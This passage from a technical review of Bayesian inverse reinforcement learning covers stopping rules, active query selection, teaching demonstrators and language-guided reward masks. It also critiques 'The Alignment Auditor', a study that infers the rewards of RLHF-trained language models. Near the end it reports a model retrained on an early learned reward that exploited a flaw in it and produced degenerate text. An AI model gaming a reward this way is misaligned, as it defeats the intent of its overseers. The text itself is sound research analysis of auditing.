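In a further test, the robot received either clear demonstrations or ambiguous ones, which repeated earlier demonstrations or were consistent with many different rewards. The more ambiguous the demonstrations were, the more of them the robot requested. This ability to adjust the number of demonstrations is the main advantage over collecting a fixed number.

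The rule also remained more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of stopping too early, the more dangerous error, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. These mistakes were scattered, and scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, unlike the systematic mistake of the demonstrator who misjudges the distance to the laptop. That person wants to spare the laptop but takes the direct route 73% of the time, so there is a 53% chance that the first two demonstrations are both direct. If both are, the posterior probability of haste is 96% and the rule stops with a value-at-risk of 0, even though the nEVD of the direct route is 2 under the demonstrator's real objective.

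Eleven people took part in a study with the grid and driving tasks. They gave demonstrations one at a time through a web page until the robot signalled that it had enough. They did not know which stopping rule it was using. Afterwards they rated the learned policy from 1 to 5. The threshold for the regret rule was 0.3 and α was 0.95.

| Measure | Regret rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|
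| Share of grid states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of driving states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Average rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrators, who acted in states chosen at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people picked more informative states. On average, 14% of people's actions in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, which is within the range where the rule still worked in simulation.

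The study is a fair test of whether the rule works with ordinary human errors, but a weak test of what happens when the learner's assumptions are wrong. In the grid, participants followed a reward that the researchers had given them, and in the driving task they wrote their own from a list of the learner's features. No participant's reward could therefore depend on something the learner had no feature for, whereas the coffee demonstrators kept the cup away from their bodies even though the robot had no feature for that.

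### Five demonstrations or a million

Earlier methods also came with guarantees about regret, but they required a very different number of demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations two of these methods require in a set of grid worlds, at 95% confidence. The methods come from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning* (2004) and Syed and Schapire's *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (2007).

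| Method | nEVD at most 0.1 | At most 0.2 | At most 0.3 | At most 0.4 | At most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 406,014 | 180,451 | 101,504 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 913,532 | 406,014 | 228,383 | 146,166 |

The gap is wider than it looks, because each demonstration here is a whole trajectory rather than a single action. A five-by-five grid has only 25 states, so 25 actions, one in each state, would show everything a perfectly consistent demonstrator does in it.

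The older guarantees require so much data because they use only the demonstrator's average feature totals, such as the average number of steps near the laptop, and ignore most of what a demonstration reveals. If each of the robot's average totals is within ε of the demonstrator's, then the robot's value is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, so the learner doesn't have to identify the true reward. But it has to estimate the averages from random trajectories, and the guarantees limit the estimation error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded quantities. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the threshold in the table quadruples the number of trajectories required.

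The guarantee also has to hold for the worst-case reward. Brown and Niekum show that this reward puts all its weight on the feature whose totals differ most between the recordings and the robot's behaviour. If the recordings happen to contain slightly more steps than the robot takes, the worst case is a demonstrator who enjoys long journeys, even if every choice in the recordings suggests the opposite. The Bayesian rule gives such a reward very little probability, so the reward hardly affects the value-at-risk.

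In exchange for its small number, the Bayesian rule relies on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, with a β that the learner knows or can guess well enough.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features.
- The prior is reasonable. Trinh and colleagues use a uniform one. With a prior that was narrow and wrong, the rule could stop after the first demonstration.
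- The learner knows the environment well enough to compute the value of any policy under any reward, which is the knowledge that most of the samples in Metelli and colleagues' bounds pay for.

The older bounds need no prior and no model of how people make mistakes, but they do need the features, and they limit regret only if the demonstrator is optimal. Their "95%" is the share of possible sets of demonstrations for which the guarantee holds, whatever the true reward is, while the Bayesian rule's "95%" is a probability under the learner's own posterior. The simulated demonstrators were optimal or made scattered mistakes, so those results show that the Bayesian rule works when its assumptions are roughly true. The table does not show that five demonstrations give the same protection as a million.

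### Low regret with a wide posterior

If a machine has a single job, there is a good case for judging the learner by regret alone. Its owner wants the coffee delivered safely and may not care which reward the machine has learned. Recovering the exact reward is often impossible, in which case a rule that required it would never stop. In the cup example, the regret rule stops after two detours, although the laptop and the bystander still have equal probabilities.

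Regret can be low even when the posterior is wide, provided that one policy is nearly optimal under every reward that still has appreciable probability. This is true of the laptop and the bystander in the original scene. It is also true of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, as long as the environment stays the same. More demonstrations would then improve the learner's account of the person without improving the robot's behavior.

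This stops being true when the laptop is on the other side of the table, where one short route passes the laptop and the other passes the bystander. Suppose the arm's random policy picks equally among the two short routes and the long detour. Whichever short route the robot plans to take, the nEVD is 2 with a probability of almost one half. A robot that computed its regret for this scene would rightly keep asking for demonstrations, but more detours past the original table would never lower the nEVD. The rule can therefore detect harmful ambiguity, provided that the robot is told where it will work.

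A low value-at-risk can also hide a serious danger. At the 95% level, a 4% probability that the policy does something the person would find intolerable does not affect the result. Raising α to 0.99 would make that probability count, but would require more demonstrations. The rule also averages over starting states, so it may miss a policy that is disastrous from a rare one.

The choice of random policy also matters. If the random policy waved the cup around and scored 100 units below the best route, then the direct route, which scores 2 units below the best when the laptop matters, would have an nEVD of 0.02. That is below even a strict threshold of 0.1, so the robot could stop before learning whether the laptop mattered. If a safe policy already exists, it can replace the random policy as the baseline. Trinh and colleagues tested a version of the rule that stops once the robot is confident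 of improving on an existing policy by a chosen percentage, and it was about as accurate as the original.

Some uses of a reward involve more than one policy. An engineer might use it to rank several designs, combine it with other goals, or explain to the demonstrator what the robot has inferred they care about. A learner that stopped at two detours could not reliably give that explanation, because it would not yet have determined which of two quite different motives the demonstrator had.

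## Which demonstrations, and what other evidence, tell rival objectives apart

In the cup example, a single demonstration with the laptop on the other side might show whether the demonstrator is protecting the laptop or the bystander. More detours past the original table would not, however many the learner saw. A learner that can choose its next demonstration needs a way to find scenes that distinguish between rival objectives.

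### Expected information gain

Expected information gain (EIG) measures how useful a demonstration is likely to be before anyone gives it. For a scene x, it is the average amount by which a demonstration d in that scene would reduce the entropy of the posterior:

EIG(x) = H(R|D) − E_d[H(R|D, d)].

The average runs over everything the demonstrator might do, weighted by the learner's current predictions. The same quantity has a second form that is often easier to compute:

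EIG(x) = H(d|x, D) − E_R[H(d|x, R)].

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because people choose imperfectly. The difference is the uncertainty that arises because the rewards that are still plausible predict different choices. In active IRL, the learner scores the available scenes in this or a similar way and asks for a demonstration in the one with the highest score.

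The table lists scores for three scenes, for the learner that has seen two detours, with β = 1. In the second scene, the demonstrator can take a short route past the laptop, another past the bystander, or an eight-step detour that avoids both. In the third, three equally short routes all avoid both.

| Scene | Uncertainty about the route (bits) | Uncertainty if the reward were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
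| Original table | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Laptop on the other side | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Three equivalent routes | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

The learner has 1.07 bits of uncertainty left. One run in the second scene should remove 0.76 bits, nearly 40 times as much as another detour past the original table. If the demonstrator takes the route past the bystander, the probability of "spare the laptop" rises to 97%. The demonstrator has a 12% chance of taking the long detour, which would leave the laptop and bystander objectives equally probable.

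The demonstrator is hardest to predict in the third scene, but a choice made there can't help tell the candidate rewards apart, because the demonstrator would pick at random under all of them.

### Asking about the reward or about the policy

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an earlier method can choose uninformative queries because it requests a trajectory from wherever the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. One of their grid worlds has a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, so every action there has the same result and a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses among them at random. The earlier method queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two methods based on expected information gain learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 random versions of the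 test.

Reward-EIG is meant for learning about the reward itself, which suits someone who wants to know what drives a person or an animal, while PAC-EIG is meant for finding a reliable policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which the second method would fail if it sought information about regret. A safe action is worth 0, and two other actions are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It takes the safe action, because gambling would lose 25 on average. Its regret is 50 whichever way round the values are, so it has nothing to learn about its regret and would never ask which action is worth 50.

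PAC-EIG compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative separately. Each comparison has one of three labels: the policy's action is correct, nearly correct (it loses less than (1 − γ)ε) or wrong. If every choice loses less than (1 − γ)ε, the discounted losses add up to less than ε. The learner asks for the demonstration it expects to be most informative about these labels.

This leads to a guarantee. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and no policy yet meets the standard. In some state, there must then be a probability of at least δ/S that the learner's action is wrong. But the learner picks the action most likely to be best, so there is also a probability of at least 1/A that its action is correct. A Boltzmann demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching one in that state has an EIG of at least

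δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S).

The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is at most log(3)·SA(A − 1) nats. Dividing this by the minimum gain gives an upper limit on the expected number of queries. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, that limit is about nine trillion. In an experiment with these settings, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard by the 50th query. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that their bound is tight. It is useful mainly because it proves that the learner cannot stop making progress while the policy is still unreliable.

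In that experiment the agent always started in one of two cells, so much of the grid was irrelevant. The weighted method had clearly lower regret than Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk method of Brown, Cui and Niekum, both of which used queries to learn about rewards that mattered little to the policy. In smaller grids where the agent could start anywhere, the methods based on EIG did better on both reward entropy and regret than all the earlier methods except the value-at-risk method, which roughly matched them. In such a grid, most of what the learner can find out about the reward also improves its policy.

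All the demonstrators in these tests followed the Boltzmann model, and the learner used the true β. If a demonstrator misjudges distances, better questions may only make the learner settle on the wrong objective sooner.

### When choosing helps

Under favourable conditions, a learner that chooses its questions needs to ask very few. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of M candidate rewards and work out the best action in every state under each one. The learner then asks about a state where the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, are most evenly divided. Each answer is evidence against candidates that hold a large share of the probability, although the learner must allow for mistaken answers. The number of queries needed to find the right candidate with probability 1 − δ grows with log(M/δ).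 With δ = 0.05, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises this logarithm by only 70%.

This result holds only if the candidates are related, so that an answer in one state gives information about others. If the candidates include every possible policy, the best action in one state reveals nothing about the best action elsewhere. The learner then has to ask about every state, and Melo and Lopes expect a negligible gain from choosing the order of its questions. A single run past the relocated laptop can settle what the arm should do in other rooms because the list of features is short.

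The learner also needs a reliable posterior, since EIG depends on which rewards the learner still considers plausible. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways of computing the posterior on 100 random grids, each with 64 cells and five short demonstrations. The reference method is ValueWalk, the sampler from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper's own method, QVIRL, fits a joint distribution over the Q-values. AVRIL is the older approximation that KD-BIRL was compared with. The last column shows return on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

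| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

AVRIL is overconfident because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which removes much of the uncertainty about the reward. When each method chose up to 30 queries by Reward-EIG, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten, since an overconfident learner has already ruled out rewards that its queries should be testing.

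The same paper compares actively chosen demonstrations with randomly chosen ones in a spacecraft-landing game. The learner began with one trajectory, then picked starting points from 100 candidates and received ten steps of expert play from each one it picked. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk method substantially outperformed random choice. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw images, but only from fixed recordings, so it is unclear whether choosing queries helps at that scale.

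Computing information gain can be slow. Brown and colleagues timed a method that uses it to choose which of the robot's own trajectories a person should criticise. That method took about 866 seconds per query, too long for a person waiting beside a robot arm, while the value-at-risk method took 0.01 seconds. The information-gain method learned more from each query, but the value-at-risk method still did better than random choice.

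### People who mean to teach

Demonstrators can also choose informative demonstrations themselves. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people acted differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicts. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop might normally curve slightly around it, but take a much wider detour when teaching, because the extra steps make it obvious that they are keeping the coffee away from the laptop.

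A simple version of such a model starts with a literal learner, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The teacher favours demonstrations that would lead this learner to the right reward. For example, suppose there are three routes past a laptop, and the demonstrator either wants to spare it or is in a hurry. Each step has a weight of −1 under both motives, while each unit of exposure has a weight of −2 under the first and 0 under the second. The two motives are equally probable at first, and β is 1. The teacher chooses each route with probability proportional to the fourth power of the probability that the literal learner would give to the true motive after seeing that route.

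| Route | Steps | Exposure | Doing: spare / hurry | Teaching: spare / hurry | Literal learner's probability of "spare" | Same, for a learner that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 2 | 9% / 71% | 0.02% / 99% | 11% | 0.02% |
| Slight curve | 7 | 0.5 | 67% / 26% | 31% / 1% | 72% | 97% |
| Wide swing | 9 | 0 | 24% / 4% | 69% / 0.04% | 87% | 99.9% |

The slight curve is the best route for someone who wants to spare the laptop, but the wide swing is better evidence of that motive. A learner that knows it is being taught should change the likelihood in Bayes' rule from the probability that someone with a given objective would take a route to the probability that a teacher would choose that route to convey the objective. It can then also learn from the routes the teacher didn't choose. A teacher whose objective was to hurry would have gone straight, so even a slight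 curve makes it 97% probable that the objective is to spare the laptop.

The literal learner benefits from teaching too. If it guesses the more probable motive after one demonstration, it is right 81% of the time when the person is just doing the task and 99% when they are teaching. This agrees with the finding in *Showing versus doing* that even standard IRL algorithms learn better from deliberate teaching. In this example, modelling the teacher makes the learner more confident without changing its guess.

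That extra confidence is harmful if the demonstrator isn't teaching. Someone in a hurry who is just doing the task takes the curve or the wide swing 29% of the time. The literal learner then assigns the wrong motive a probability of 72% or 87%, which a later demonstration can easily reverse, while the learner that expects teaching assigns it at least 97%.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mistakes a robot can make, reading a teacher literally and reading an ordinary demonstrator as a teacher. It models the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared payoff, and proves that the second mistake never gives a better result than the first. A teacher's demonstrations are by definition the best ones for a literal learner, so this learner does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary demonstrator. With an ordinary demonstrator, no learner does better than a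 literal one, because the literal learner's model of the person is correct. A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach should therefore have the robot read their demonstrations literally.

The proof assumes a teacher who teaches a literal learner as well as possible, which real people only approximate. People may also signal in ways that a reward model does not represent. Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration takes on special significance when both sides understand that the demonstrator is trying to communicate. A robot without that understanding could mistake a pause beside the laptop, meant as "look at this", for a wish to linger there.

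### Indifference and inattention

Most people who demonstrate a task are not perfect teachers, and a common reason is that they cannot attend to everything at once. While keeping a cup upright and steering around obstacles, someone may let its distance from the laptop vary without meaning anything by it. Merker, Walker and Bobu model this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* by giving each feature its own β:

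P(τ|w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + … + β_k w_k f_k(τ)).

Here β_i measures how much attention the demonstrator pays to feature i. The likelihood depends only on the products β_i w_i, so a weak preference looks the same as a strong one for a feature the demonstrator pays little attention to. More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two, as with the demonstrator who perceives only a quarter of the laptop's exposure. Even if the learner knew that someone's attention was a tenth of normal, it would need about a hundred times as many demonstrations to estimate the weight as precisely as it could at normal attention, because the information each demonstration gives about the weight is proportional to β_i².

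Their robot first looks for features that the person may have neglected. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a demonstrator either pursued or ignored that feature. It needs the simulations because some features vary more than others regardless of what the demonstrator wants. For every possible set of neglected features, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances by a prior, then picks the most probable set. The prior comes from a language model's estimate of which features a typical person would care about, and it keeps the robot from asking about the fork.

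High variance could mean the person was either indifferent or distracted, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The person will now keep away from the laptop if they care about it, but otherwise has no reason to. When the robot combines the two batches, it assumes the person paid high attention to the named features in the new batch and low attention to them in the old one. It assumes the reverse for all other features.

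In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more that focused on whichever feature the robot asked about. When one feature had been neglected, the robot recovered the reward better than robots that asked about random features, and nearly as well as one told which feature was missing. Height above the table was a partial exception. Paths that did well on the other three features happened to stay low, so the learned reward was already good before the robot asked any questions.

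Twelve people then guided a real arm, each giving three extra demonstrations per task in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in reward as a fraction of the range of rewards across the test trajectories.

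| Extra demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot's plan | −0.016 |
| After the robot named the feature | +0.021 |
| Same demonstrations as in the row above, without the attention weights | −0.017 |

The difference between naming the feature and the other two conditions was statistically significant, but the last row shows that the gain depended entirely on the weighting. Demonstrations that followed the robot's explanation did about as much harm as unguided ones when they were treated as ordinary demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although the trend still favoured naming the feature. They defend the original comparison on the grounds that only the explanation gives the robot reason to assume where people directed their attention. That is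 reasonable, but it leaves little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were more informative.

After the explanation, participants mostly reported emphasising the feature it named. The other features varied more, as expected if participants were less careful about them. An ordinary learner could infer from this variation that those features mattered less, which may be why the unweighted result was so poor. But participants also disagreed more about the named feature. The standard deviation of their average distances from the person rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it. Some took "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could.

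Two parts of the method have not been tested with people. The researchers always chose which feature the robot named, so the study never used the variance test. Participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered, so none of them was indifferent to any feature.

### Saying what matters

A sentence such as "stay away from the laptop" can settle in a moment what no number of detours could. Hwang and colleagues use such instructions to tell the learner which parts of the scene to ignore. For each demonstration and its instruction ℓ, a language model marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). They call this list a mask. A neural network then learns the reward from all the demonstrations together, with a masking loss added to the usual objective:

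L_mask = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾|ℓ) − r(s|ℓ)|.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its jth number. The loss is positive whenever changing an irrelevant number changes the reward. If the person and the laptop were equally far from every demonstrated path, a reward based on either distance fits the demonstrations. But when the instruction is about the laptop, the loss penalizes a reward based on distance to the person. The mask therefore works like a prior that depends on the instruction.

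In simulation, Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher. Their learner generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. A learner given the same instructions without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many to do equally well. On a real robot arm, the trajectory with the highest learned reward had 45% less regret than without masks, or 59% less when the researchers supplied correct masks. The network returns a single reward, so these results show better generalisation but don't measure how far a posterior would have narrowed.

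A mask that keeps an irrelevant number leaves some of the original ambiguity in place, while one that removes a relevant number steers the learner away from the true reward. Hwang and colleagues measured both errors, using precision (the share of numbers marked relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that the mask keeps).

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
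| Clear ("stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague ("stay away") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The masks never removed anything relevant when the instructions were clear, but they removed about a tenth of what was relevant when the instructions were vague. Clarification didn't reduce that error.

How much harm a wrong mask does depends on how the learner uses it. Setting every number marked irrelevant to zero worked well with perfect masks. With the language model's masks it worked badly, and more demonstrations made it worse, probably because the learner could never recover information that the mask had deleted. The masking loss only penalizes the use of that information, so the learner can still use a number marked irrelevant if the demonstrations clearly depend on it. With the language model's masks, a learner trained with this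 loss still did better than one without masks.

To clarify a vague instruction, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for what the demonstrator was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time. But this method uses the demonstration to interpret the instruction, so it cannot help when the demonstration is ambiguous in the same way. If the instruction is "Stay away" and the path avoids both the laptop and the person, the language model is told to return both readings, and the learner still can't tell which is right.

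Even clear instructions depend on a shared view of the scene. In a teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that differences in what the teacher and learner could perceive harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. For example, a robot that cannot see the laptop gains little from being told about it, but it can still follow a demonstrated path that avoids it.

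Masking can only select from features the learner already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also lets a correction add a feature or broaden an existing one. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot might add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics and drop an irrelevant feature for a bowl. Demonstrations then set the weights. In simulated tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, this approach earned 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, compared with 0.83 for masking a long list of features and 0.69 for only adding features. Adding a feature could also have helped in the earlier coffee experiment, which had no feature for distance to the person.

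These methods use a language model's guess about what people usually want to fill in what a sentence leaves out. The paper on feature editing acknowledges that this works for common preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. If someone wants their coffee right beside the laptop because they drink it there, the language model's guess will be wrong, and the demonstrations will have to outweigh it.

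## Whether the posterior really narrows for language models

Researchers have begun to use Bayesian IRL to infer which objective a trained language model's text reflects. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that a posterior over such objectives narrows. The researchers fitted a distribution over reward functions to models trained to avoid toxic language, and the distribution narrowed with each of five batches of data. Some of that narrowing may come from how they approximated the posterior.

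### From trajectories to text

Bou and colleagues treat each prompt as a state and each complete response, called a completion, as a single action. The task ends after that action, so there are no later states and potential shaping causes no ambiguity. The reward for a completion o is again a weighted sum of features, R(o) = θ·φ(o), where θ is the vector of reward weights. To get the features φ, they take the language model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word), average them over the completion, and rescale each average to a common spread. Unlike the distance to a laptop, these features have no names, so a reader can't tell from a large weight what behavior it rewards.

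The trajectory form of the Boltzmann model would require a sum over every text the model could have written. Bou and colleagues compare only two texts for each prompt: o⁺, written by the trained model or "expert", and o⁻, written by the untrained "baseline". With two options, the Boltzmann model becomes

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ)), with Δφ = φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻),

which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. The constant α plays the part of β.

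The expert never chose between these two texts, so it is not obvious that the fitted score is its reward. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, note that a flexible enough score, fitted to such pairs, ranks texts by how much more probable they are under the expert than under the baseline. The usual training method maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength b, for departing from a reference model. If the baseline π_B is that reference model and training reaches its optimum, the expert's probabilities are

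π_E(o|p) = π_B(o|p) exp(R\*(o)/b) / Z(p),

where Z(p) makes the probabilities for prompt p sum to one. The log of the ratio π_E/π_B is then R\*(o)/b − log Z(p), and the last term cancels because both texts answer the same prompt. In this ideal case, the pairs identify the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a weighted sum of fixed features may be unable to express the reward. The fitted score may then also reflect side effects of training that happen to distinguish the two models' writing.

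### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues trained their experts by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. A toxicity classifier replaced human raters, so the researchers knew the true reward. They used seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings, and each completion was about 20 tokens long. For a second task, they used a conversation data set and a reward model for helpfulness.

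The prior was a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance for every weight. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they approximated it by a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights (a factorised, or mean-field, approximation). They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The table shows the results after five rounds. AUROC is the chance that the learned reward scores a random good text above a random bad one.

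| Task and model | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC for single texts | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 | −897 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 | −778 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 | −1,184 |

For the smaller Llama model on toxicity, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix fell in every round while accuracy rose. The larger model showed the same pattern on helpfulness. Bou and colleagues take a steady fall as concrete evidence that ambiguity is shrinking.

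They also interpret the larger model's lower log-determinants as a sign that its reward is easier to identify. But the log-determinant adds up the log-variances of all the weights, and the larger model has more weights. The hidden states of the two Llama models contain 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. If the features use all of them, the typical variance on the toxicity task is about 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger one, so the larger model's posterior is wider per weight. Bou and colleagues don't report the prior variance, so we can't tell how far either posterior has moved from its prior.

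The evidence on calibration is also hard to interpret. A learner is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. One measure of this is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Bou and colleagues report a score of 0.053 for pairs with the smaller model on toxicity. Each wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.25 to the total before averaging, so a learner that ranks 24.8% of pairs wrongly can't score below 0.062. The reported accuracy and Brier score therefore can't describe the same predictions, and Bou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

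Finally, they trained the baseline again, using the posterior mean from each round as the reward. The model trained on the round-one mean exploited a flaw in that reward. Some of its completions collapsed into fragments such as "Edit. And", and it ended up more toxic than the models trained on later means. With the means from rounds two to five, completions stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as far as with the true reward.

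This is good evidence that the later rewards were more useful. It fits the view that ambiguity comes partly from a shortage of data, since round one used only a fifth of the pairs. But the training used only the posterior mean, so it would have had the same result if the posterior around that mean had been ten times wider.

### One batch or five rounds

Bou and colleagues also compared the five-round procedure with a single round of inference, using the smaller Llama model on the toxicity task.

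| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to the weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |

They conclude that updating in rounds makes the reward much more identifiable, even where accuracy is similar. Exact Bayesian updating can't have this effect. For two batches D₁ and D₂,

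P(θ|D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂|θ) [P(D₁|θ) P(θ)].

The bracketed term is proportional to the posterior after the first batch, which serves as the prior for the second. Multiplying by both likelihoods at once gives the same product, so the result depends only on the total evidence. In the two-feature example with r = 0.95, ten demonstrations, given in five rounds of two, raise the precision of the difference from 1 to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The final variance is 0.667, the same as if all ten arrived together.

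How to interpret the comparison therefore depends on whether both conditions used the same pairs, which Bou and colleagues don't say. The accuracies suggest that they did. Accuracy rose from round to round, so if "single round" meant only the first fifth of the data, its accuracy should have been lower than the five-round result, but it was slightly higher. However, Bou and colleagues also say that sequential updates reduce the exploitation of flaws "in comparison to single-round inference", and the experiment they cite for this compares round one with the later rounds, which suggests that "single round" did mean only the first round.

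The size of the gap also looks like an effect of more data. If the prior variance is 1, all 2,048 weights are equally uncertain, and each fifth of the data adds the same amount of information, then a log-determinant of −196 after one fifth implies about −830 after all five, which is not far from −897.

If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the comparison confirms that five times as much data narrows the approximate posterior. That would be unsurprising and not an advantage of working in rounds.

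If both conditions used all the pairs, they gave the learner the same information about the reward and have the same exact posterior, so the gap must come from the computation. The single fit may have stopped too early, since it had 3,000 optimisation steps and the five rounds had 15,000 in total. The mean-field approximation alone would not explain the gap if the likelihood were bell-shaped, because the precision of each weight would add up in the same way across rounds. With the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the information in a pair depends on the current weights, so small differences are possible. Discarding the correlations after every round can also shift the posterior mean.

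The gap is also smaller than it looks. A difference of 701 spread over 2,048 weights makes the typical standard deviation about 16% smaller. Fitting both procedures to the same pairs until each converges would show whether any gap remains.

### Why a factorised posterior looks too narrow

Even with the same data and a fully converged fit, a mean-field approximation can make a posterior look much more concentrated than it is. The fitting procedure chooses the factorised distribution q that minimises KL(q‖P), where P is the exact posterior. If P is normal with precision matrix Λ (the inverse of its covariance matrix), the best q has the correct mean, and its variance for weight i is

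1/Λᵢᵢ.

This is how uncertain the learner would be about weight i if it knew all the other weights. In the laptop and person example, it is the uncertainty about the laptop's reward weight when the person's is known.

After n demonstrations in the two-feature example, the precision matrix has 1 + n on the diagonal and nr off the diagonal. The mean-field variance of each weight is therefore 1/(1 + n), whatever the correlation r. Because the weights are uncorrelated under q and have equal variances, their difference has the same variance too. The table compares the two posteriors for n = 10.

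| Correlation r | Exact variance of the difference | Mean-field variance of the difference | Exact log-determinant | Mean-field log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.667 | 0.091 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.091 | −3.0 | −4.8 |

With r = 0.95, the mean-field variance of the difference is about a seventh of the true variance, and with r = 1 it is an eleventh. Suppose again that the demonstrations favour neither feature, so the posterior is centred on "avoid both". With r = 0.95, the density at "avoid the laptop" is 22% of the density at the centre in the exact posterior, but less than 0.002% in the mean-field approximation. A learner using the approximation would therefore rule out an objective that the demonstrations give little evidence against.

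More data make the error worse when r = 1. After 390 demonstrations, the mean-field variance of the difference is 0.0026, while the true variance is still 1. The mean-field log-determinant falls with every batch in which the features vary, even if no batch contains any information about which feature matters. We would therefore expect a steady fall over five rounds whether or not the learner was resolving the ambiguity.

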